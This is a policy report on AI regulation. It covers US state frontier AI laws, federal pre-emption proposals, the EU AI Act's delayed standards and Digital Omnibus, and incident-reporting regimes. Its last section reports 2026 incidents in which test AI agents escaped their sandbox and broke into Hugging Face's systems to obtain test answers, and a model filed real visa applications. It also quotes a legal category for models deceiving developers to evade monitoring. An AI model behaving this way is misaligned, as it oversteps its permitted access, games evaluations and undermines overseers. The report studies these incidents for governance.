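New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law and removed the ban on releasing certain risky models. The amended act takes effect on 1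 January 2027.

New York's law therefore became weaker as it became more similar to California's. Andrews, reporting for IAPP, traced the changes to pressure from the technology industry, although the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers bills up to June 2026 and found a similar pattern across the states. The strictest bills won little support, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The California and New York legislatures both acknowledge in the text of their laws that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Critics of harmonisation who expect a common text to settle near what companies already do can point to this episode.

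On 6 July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which uses the same template as earlier state laws but adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The shared template did not stop Illinois from requiring more, and it made the addition easy to see.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws form a patchwork or a national framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Skadden, says that Illinois added to "an emerging patchwork". *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". Illinois lawmakers favoured the second description. They estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The second description fits the frameworks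 and model reports better, because a developer publishes them to the whole country at once. The registration and audit requirements are closer to a patchwork.

Auditing could become the most awkward part of state AI regulation. California enacted two auditing laws in September 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Its worry is reasonable, because if Illinois and California came to expect different qualifications, a developer might have to pay two auditors to examine the same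 records.

State rules outside frontier safety apply to much smaller companies. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The complaint about the burden on small firms applies to laws like AB 2013.

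### Attempts in Washington to override the states

A proposal in Congress's 2025 budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It set no federal safety rules in their place. A compromise shortened the pause to five years before the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

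President Trump then turned to an executive order, which he signed on 11 December 2025. It tells federal agencies to challenge state laws deemed to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies would not face "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress had not passed such a standard. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute. To defeat one, an agency must persuade a court that it violates the Constitution or an existing federal law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal pre-emption move since that month. In late November 2026 it still maintained that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*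 (2026).

In March 2026 the White House told Congress what it wanted in a federal AI statute. Biometric Update reports that states could keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers, and would still control their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the administration called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

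On 4 June, days after an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan text, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would pre-empt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. In exchange, it would write much of the state template into federal law. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and model reports and, starting within a year, hire a federally licensed auditor every six months. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

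The bill's sponsors preferred to say that the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill does not distinguish this from pre-emption. State attorneys general would still enforce the new federal duties.

A line between development and deployment would also be hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the example of chatbots. A state could probably keep a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public. But if the law required a company to change how it trains or tests the model before release, a court might treat it as regulating development. Companies would then face less uncertainty about fifty legislatures but more about the courts, at least for the first few years.

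Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their proposal in July and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a stand-alone bill that keeps the audits and transparency reports. The June draft had exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, which could have left out a well-funded laboratory with few customers. According to a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, the new bill instead ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development, a better guide to who can build a frontier model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

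In September Reuters reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarised the report, the government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, the company could appeal to a federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Senator Maria Cantwell had put forward a separate frontier AI framework by early October. In late November, plans emerged in the House for a federal law that would set a minimum and keep stronger state laws in place.

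On 6 December 2026 none of these proposals was law. SB 53 was in force, the RAISE Act was due to take effect in less than four weeks, and Illinois had enacted its statute. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' success in the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork in place for now but thinks it could lead to a federal standard.

### Is the complaint about variety or strictness?

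Almost everyone in this dispute claims to want uniform rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the libertarian Cato Institute's response to Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law can help consumers and industry only if it is "unifying" and pre-emptive, because a patchwork has proved "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" for other digital technologies. Supporters of the RAISE Act also praised it for creating "a unified benchmark" with California, and Governor Gavin Newsom called for robust national rules on the day he signed California's audit laws.

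Companies' behaviour is better evidence of what they object to than their slogans are. A company that objects only to differences between state laws should accept a demanding rule if it applies everywhere, and should have little quarrel with states that copy one another. OpenAI roughly fits that description. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, says Congress should pass mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. Until it does, the company wants states to converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI supported all three state frontier laws, including the audits in Illinois. It also endorsed California's SB 813, though it said it would prefer federal standards for assessors.

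OpenAI has interests here too. It can meet duties that would strain a smaller rival, although it proposes to apply them only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. It says that it previously declined to endorse some of the California bills it now supports, and that it changed its mind because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Its support for strict rules is recent and could change again. Still, OpenAI endorses several overlapping state laws, so it evidently finds the overlap tolerable.

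The White House's December order objects to state laws that impede a *minimally burdensome* standard, so its complaint is at least partly about how strict the laws are. Under that test, demanding laws would still be a problem if all fifty states adopted the same ones, and differences between states might not be a problem if the laws required little.

Reactions to the June draft also suggest that the content of a federal rule matters more than uniformity. The draft offered industry the pre-emption it had sought, but according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it. Safety groups rejected it even though it would have required audits twice as often as Illinois does. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill turns the floor on state legislation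 into "a federal ceiling". He was defending the states' freedom to respond to new dangers, which is important when models change faster than Congress legislates.

The complaint that state laws differ too much is weak for the frontier laws, because three states wrote nearly the same duties and the remaining differences mostly require a large company to do some filing and pay a fee. The complaint is stronger for auditing and for rules that reach small developers. Anyone who cites "fifty discordant standards" as a reason to repeal SB 53 probably objects to the law itself rather than to differences between states.

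### A single rule and no rule

The effect of pre-emption depends heavily on what Congress puts in place of the state laws, as the Illinois audit requirement shows. Under the 2025 moratorium, Illinois could not have enforced an audit requirement, and no developer anywhere would have had a legal duty to hire an auditor. The June draft would have required audits in all fifty states. If Congress passed a pre-emptive law that covered the same subject but omitted audits, the Illinois requirement would disappear and no state could revive it. If Congress instead set a minimum, as the late-November House plans would, Illinois could keep its requirement and developers would have to follow both federal and state rules.

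The moratorium would have ended the differences between states by removing their rules without replacing the protections. The June draft would have replaced the state frontier laws with comparable federal duties, but it would also have struck down AB 2013's training-data summaries, limited transparency duties to frontier AI, and replaced part of the watermarking law with voluntary NIST standards. Whether those last three changes would be a loss depends on what one thinks of the state laws. Trahan's office presented dropping the summaries and narrowing the transparency duties as relief for start-ups and open-source developers, and it may well be right about them.

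Pre-emption could also leave gaps because of timing or omissions. If it began on the day the President signed the June draft, but developers had a year to hire their first licensed auditor, Illinois's audit duty could lapse months before the federal one started. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California gives employees who work on safety risks legal protection and an anonymous channel inside the company. If the bill's pre-emption reached those provisions, employees would lose them without a federal replacement. Congress could prevent both problems by making each state duty lapse only when an equivalent federal one takes effect.

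States pre-empt local rules too. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither legislature could easily argue that central rules are always worse. But each set its own rule when it overrode local ones, which the moratorium did not do. The Institute for Law & AI took a similar view of the June draft. It opposed passing the bill as written but thought a version with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

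### What carries over to sovereign states

Countries have no equivalent of Congress that can make law for all of them. A treaty binds only the governments that agree to it, so a majority of countries cannot impose a common AI law or a moratorium on the rest. The most useful American example for them is therefore what the states did without Congress. New York copied California's definitions, and Illinois copied both and added an audit. Governments elsewhere can copy each other's rules in the same way, without a treaty or a new institution, if one of them has written rules worth adopting.

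Countries would find it harder than American states to converge on AI rules. The states share a language, a Supreme Court and most of the same companies, and none of them has its own army or export controls to protect. The threat of federal pre-emption may also have encouraged them to converge, since a visible patchwork would have strengthened the case for overriding their laws. Most important, New York could borrow California's text without worrying that California was a strategic rival. A European legislature thinking of borrowing a Chinese rule, or a Chinese ministry an American one, would have to consider who gains from the choice.

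The White House's argument for a single national rule is also in tension with its support for local control abroad, as in Kratsios's New Delhi speech. It says a single rule is needed because AI development crosses state lines. AI development crosses national borders too, so that argument, if it is sound, also supports international rules. The administration can answer that Californians elect members of Congress, while no comparable body represents people of different countries. That is a serious objection to a world regulator, but not to governments choosing to accept one another's tests.

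A federal law could also make it easier for allies to recognise American safety documents. Today, a foreign regulator that wants to accept them has to deal with state offices: California's emergency services agency, New York's financial regulator and whichever office administers the Illinois law. A federal regulator could negotiate recognition for the whole country. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without creating such a regulator, allies would have nobody to negotiate with and no mandatory American safety documents to recognise.

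## The European Union's AI Act and its delayed technical standards

The European Union has a single AI law for its whole market, something Congress has not passed for the United States. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few practices and sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, which are either systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending, or safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Chatbots and deepfakes fall under lighter transparency rules, and providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

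The AI Act sets the aims for high-risk systems and leaves most of the technical detail to European standards. For example, it requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. The standards were supposed to be ready before the requirements took effect, but they ran so late that the EU postponed the requirements in July 2026.

### How a standard acquires legal force

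Article 17 of the Act requires a company that sells a tool for sorting job applications, for example, to run a quality management system, with documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The easier way to prove compliance is to follow a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a particular law.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how such a standard is developed. The Commission sends the European standards organisations a request listing the legal requirements to cover. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the text while Commission officials observe. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A product that complies with a cited standard is then presumed to conform to the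 requirements the standard covers, and the burden of proving otherwise falls on authorities.

Following a technical standard gives a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only once the Commission has cited that standard. The first standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, was approved in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission did not cite it until 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Until then, a company that followed every clause gained no legal advantage. BSI, the British national standards body, was already advertising a presumption of conformity on 23 July, twelve weeks before the citation, in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

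The presumption is also limited to Article 17, which EN 18286 supports, so the maker of the hiring tool still has to show by other means that its training data are sound and that a person can overrule the software. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and each standard has to go through the same steps.

Under Article 43, companies that make certain products, such as facial recognition systems, may assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards, but must hire an independent assessor, called a notified body, if the standards don't exist. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, recalls that, for the same reason, nearly all makers of internet-connected radio equipment had to plan for expensive notified bodies until the EU harmonised the relevant cybersecurity standards in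 2025.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard has not been cited in the Official Journal, and the Commission also says that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. An organisation can meet the standard by managing its AI well against objectives it has largely set for itself, whereas Article 17 of the Act lists what the provider of a particular product must cover.

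One of those items is a strategy for regulatory compliance, including the procedure for proving conformity. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) marks this item as absent from both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality standard. EN 18286, by contrast, follows the structure of Article 17.

The EU prefers international standards where they fit, and agreements between the European and international bodies allow it to adopt them in full, but it decided that the fit was too poor for quality management. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 also declined to develop two other central standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO/IEC, and gives the specific European context as the reason. These decisions complicate one popular remedy for the patchwork, which is to write international standards into national law. Faveri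 and colleagues recommend this for standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and cite the EU's harmonised standards as a similar practice.

A Japanese company that wants to sell to Europe may therefore need to meet two management standards, although its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will still be useful. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a new European standard, gives companies that use ISO/IEC 42001 a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system. This makes the two standards modestly interoperable, so the extra cost for a well-run firm is probably closer to that of extending its existing system than that of building a second one.

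### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to finish the standards. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the first high-risk duties were to begin, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards even if the committee had met the deadline. By September 2025, the committee expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of 2026, according to its presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

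The standards are late partly because the Commission first requested them in May 2023, when the Act was still a bill, and replaced that request in the second quarter of 2025. JTC 21's experts therefore worked for over a year without a final law and for about two years without a final request. The committee blames the technical difficulty, the need for consensus among participants from more than 20 countries, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that the EU asked for standards on subjects that had no accepted practice to write down. He notes that even mature industries wait a long time for standards, and that the revision of Europe's cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

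In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip its formal vote if the public consultation went well, leaving any comments for the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the shortcuts could undermine consensus. Their warning is reasonable, because courts and companies may have to use a flawed first edition for years.

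Despite the shortcuts, most of the JTC 21 standards were still unfinished in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, counted 18 published standards and 35 unfinished ones, including those on risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets. The German standards institute was still accepting public comments on the risk-management draft until 11 November (DIN, 2026).

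Campaigners object to who writes the standards as well as to the delays. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work, and asked for the names of the experts' employers. The European Commission answered that it holds no documents showing who employs them. It described standard-setting as a private activity whose technical content it may not dictate, though seven of its officials follow the committee and it can refuse to cite the resulting standards. CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation in the history of European AI standards. A few companies could still control the work despite wide participation. Critics who fear that common standards will suit the strongest participants have not proved their case here, but outsiders cannot check until someone publishes the experts' affiliations.

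### The Digital Omnibus

The EU changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have applied.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
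| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

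The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The legislators cited late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and argued that keeping the old dates would have raised costs without justification. Companies also lacked final guidance on which systems count as high-risk, since the Commission's guidelines were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

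The delay will weaken the Act's protections even after it ends. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin may stay there, and its maker may keep selling identical copies, without meeting the new requirements until the maker significantly changes the design. If a company launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, job applicants could go without the Act's protections for as long as private employers keep buying it. Each month of delay adds more exempt products and gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements.

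As well as loosening some rules, the Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that create intimate images of real people without their consent. It also moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. When the same corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office alone will supervise the system, with some exceptions. That should reduce the uneven enforcement across 27 administrations that Schrepel described, at least for the largest companies.

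Companies could not tell what compliance with the AI Act required even though all 27 member states had the same text, so differences between national laws did not cause the uncertainty. Companies would likely face a similar wait for the technical detail under an international AI law, and probably a longer one, since an international body would have no equivalent of the European Commission to press the drafters to finish.

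### The separate route for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models could follow a Code of Practice without waiting for JTC 21's standards. Hallensleben (2025), who chaired the committee, said the standards were distinct from the Code and concerned high-risk applications. Independent experts drafted the Code under the Commission's supervision, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, for which the Act imposes extra duties because of their "systemic risk".

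Signing the Commission's AI code is voluntary. The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show compliance.

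Signing the Code carries less legal weight than complying with a harmonised standard because, as the Omnibus confirms, codes of practice give no presumption of conformity. A signatory can rely on the Code to show how it complies, but the AI Office does not presume that it has complied.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

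Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By October the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which Euronews described as the first test of enforcement in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A request for information obliges American laboratories to explain themselves to a regulator outside the United States, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

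A developer that complies with American state law will be familiar with much of the safety work that the Code requires, such as a framework on severe risks and a report on each new model. The two systems differ more in who checks the work and what happens if it is poor.

| | EU: the Act and the Code's safety chapter | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 training operations, whatever the developer's revenue | Above 10^26, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
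| Testing | The Act requires evaluation, including attempts to defeat safeguards | Developer describes its own approach and must follow it |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Developer states how far it used them |
| Framework and model report | Full versions go to the AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary | Published, with redactions allowed |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

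A developer could run its cyber-attack test once and use the results in the EU, California and New York. In Europe, it would mainly have to do two more things: arrange outside evaluation and give officials the details that the public versions leave out. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European rules alone. European fines can also be much larger. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

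These differences are more about strictness than compatibility. A company that meets the Code has most of what it needs for the American filings, but one that meets only the American laws would still have a good deal to do in Europe. Complying with both sets of frontier safety rules therefore takes fairly little extra work for a company prepared to meet the stricter European standard.

### Does the Act keep products out of Europe?

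The European cases that Fritz and Giardini cite, involving Meta and Apple, date from 2024, before any of the Act's duties applied. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The Act could have influenced those decisions only if the companies were anticipating its rules.

The companies' stated reasons don't clearly point to the AI Act either. Fritz and Giardini attribute Meta's delay to "regulatory concerns", a phrase that could include European data protection law, which restricts the use of personal data to train models. Apple blamed competition rules. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to open some of their products to rivals, and it would apply to Apple's phones even if Europe had no AI law. Adopting California's AI rules would therefore not have removed Apple's objection.

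Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. A firm that wants a law weakened gains from blaming it for a delay, even if the product needed more work or translation. But some losses go unreported, because start-ups that never consider launching in Europe don't announce it.

Evidence since August 2025 suggests that the Act is not driving large developers away. According to European Commission guidance on the 2026 changes, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the voluntary Code and are implementing it, which companies planning to leave would be unlikely to do. This is weak evidence about small firms, however, and large developers could still release models in Europe some weeks late.

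The Omnibus has created a rough natural experiment. Officials now enforce the Act against makers of general-purpose models, but cannot enforce the high-risk duties against makers of hiring tools until December 2027. If the Act keeps products out of Europe, new general-purpose models should already launch later there than in America, and hiring tools should begin to do so as that date approaches. If data protection or competition law is the obstacle, delays should instead depend on the type of data or the size of the platform. Researchers could test this by comparing publicly announced release dates, which would be far more informative than collecting more anecdotes from 2024.

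### Do other countries copy the Act?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It can happen because companies apply the European rule everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product, or because foreign legislatures copy the law. Lancieri and colleagues doubted that the AI Act would spread as far as the EU's rule on phone chargers, and what foreign legislatures did in 2025 and 2026 mostly supports their view.

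Canada had a comprehensive bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but it lapsed when Parliament was suspended. Faveri and colleagues consider it unlikely to return in that form. The United Kingdom continued to leave AI to existing regulators in each sector, and Japan chose a law to promote AI. Colorado came closer to the European model with a law against discrimination by AI systems, but by late 2025 a task force was working on changes to it. The American states that have legislated on frontier models since then copied California.

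South Korea is the main exception. Its comprehensive AI law took effect in January 2026 and places special duties on "high-impact" AI, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk systems. Supporters of the EU's law expected it to become a world standard, and one important imitator falls short of that. The postponement gives other governments another reason to hesitate, because if they copied the high-risk chapter today, they would be adopting requirements that the EU itself does not yet apply.

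European technical standards spread beyond the EU more easily than the law does. BSI published EN 18286 as a British standard within weeks of its approval, though the United Kingdom has left the EU and has no equivalent of Article 17. This is weaker evidence of European influence than it seems, because BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, whose members publish European standards as national ones, and British firms need this one mainly to sell to EU customers. The international ISO/IEC committee also remains the larger source of AI standards. The Luxembourg data sheet lists 44 that it has published and 48 in preparation, both well above JTC 21's totals.

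The EU's and California's rules for frontier models may be similar less because one government followed the other than because both drew on company practice, since the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. If so, other allies should find the Code fairly easy to accept, but they would be accepting a document that leading companies helped to shape.

### American pressure and the European reply

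The Trump administration has opposed European technology rules since early 2025. At the Paris summit, Vice President Vance warned European governments against tightening rules on American technology companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminate against American technology firms. The Commission answered that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. In July 2025 the Commission had ruled out any pause in the AI Act's timetable, but in November it proposed a pause.

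The details fit the official explanation for the delay better than the view that Europe gave in to American pressure. The standards had missed their first deadline before the tariff threat, and the high-risk duties would have been hard to apply without them. The deferral also does little for American frontier laboratories. It mostly helps firms that sell hiring software, credit scoring and medical devices, many of them European. The duties that most affect the laboratories stayed on schedule, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to enforce those duties. If American pressure was meant to protect the frontier developers, it did not succeed, though it may have made a delay easier to agree on.

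Enforcement could still soften without any change in the law, since the AI Office decides which cases to open and how large a fine to seek. In November 2026, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same issue reported that Brussels had begun to consider a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. If talks begin, the Commission will have to negotiate with the US government while questioning American companies.

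## Reporting AI incidents to several governments at once

In 2026, AI agents that American companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI notified European officials about the best-known case but had no clear duty to notify any American state. These break-ins can help test the security half of the patchwork argument.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders that runs a public platform for sharing AI models. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyber-attacks, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards.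 The agents escaped their isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

Other developers soon found similar incidents of their own, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Anthropic disclosed four break-ins in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and British government testers reported another. In October, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. The department processed none of the applications and said that the model had not compromised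 its systems.

The public learned of these cases from the developers, the breached companies, independent researchers and government testers. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, takes this as a sign of gaps in the reporting laws that several jurisdictions already had when the break-ins happened.

### What each set of rules requires

Mandatory reporting is new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). An American developer that sells in Europe now has to consider at least four sets of rules.

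California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion as in the rest of the law
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
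- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act lists the same four.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". The definition, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act sets no deadline more specific than "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice adds specific deadlines, including one for serious cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

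The newest duty came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its account of the visa forms and other incidents, the task force said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays a report by Axios, the task force called this a national security obligation but gave no penalties or means of enforcement. A few days later it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design the reporting process. NIST and two federal security agencies then published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents during training.

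| | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | EU | US task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents; the Code specifies serious cybersecurity breaches | Incidents involving a company's models |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | AI companies |
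| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Federal officials |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Immediately |

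New York's wording about reasonable belief prevents a developer from delaying its report by delaying its decision about whether an incident occurred. Both state laws still have a weakness, because they require every frontier developer to report incidents but their fines for failing to do so apply only to large ones.

The AI Act separately requires makers of high-risk systems to notify the authority in the country where an incident occurred. They usually have 15 days, but only 10 for a death and 2 for the most severe cases, according to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*. Under the Commission's draft guidance, they must also report incidents their systems cause indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of a faulty medical analysis that harms a patient only after a clinician acts on it. Once the postponed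 high-risk rules begin, the developer of an AI model and a company that builds a hospital tool on it might therefore have to report the same injury to different European authorities.

### Why the state laws missed the Hugging Face breach

The breach injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify under the state laws only as deception. Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did. The agents bypassed restrictions, but OpenAI's public account did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California officials later said that the breach fell below their reporting threshold.

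Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident meets such conditions until someone has investigated, and that a report is supposed to start the investigation. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures even if nobody has been hurt. That seems sensible given how short the reports these states require are. Each consists of a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and a statement of whether it involved internal use of the model.

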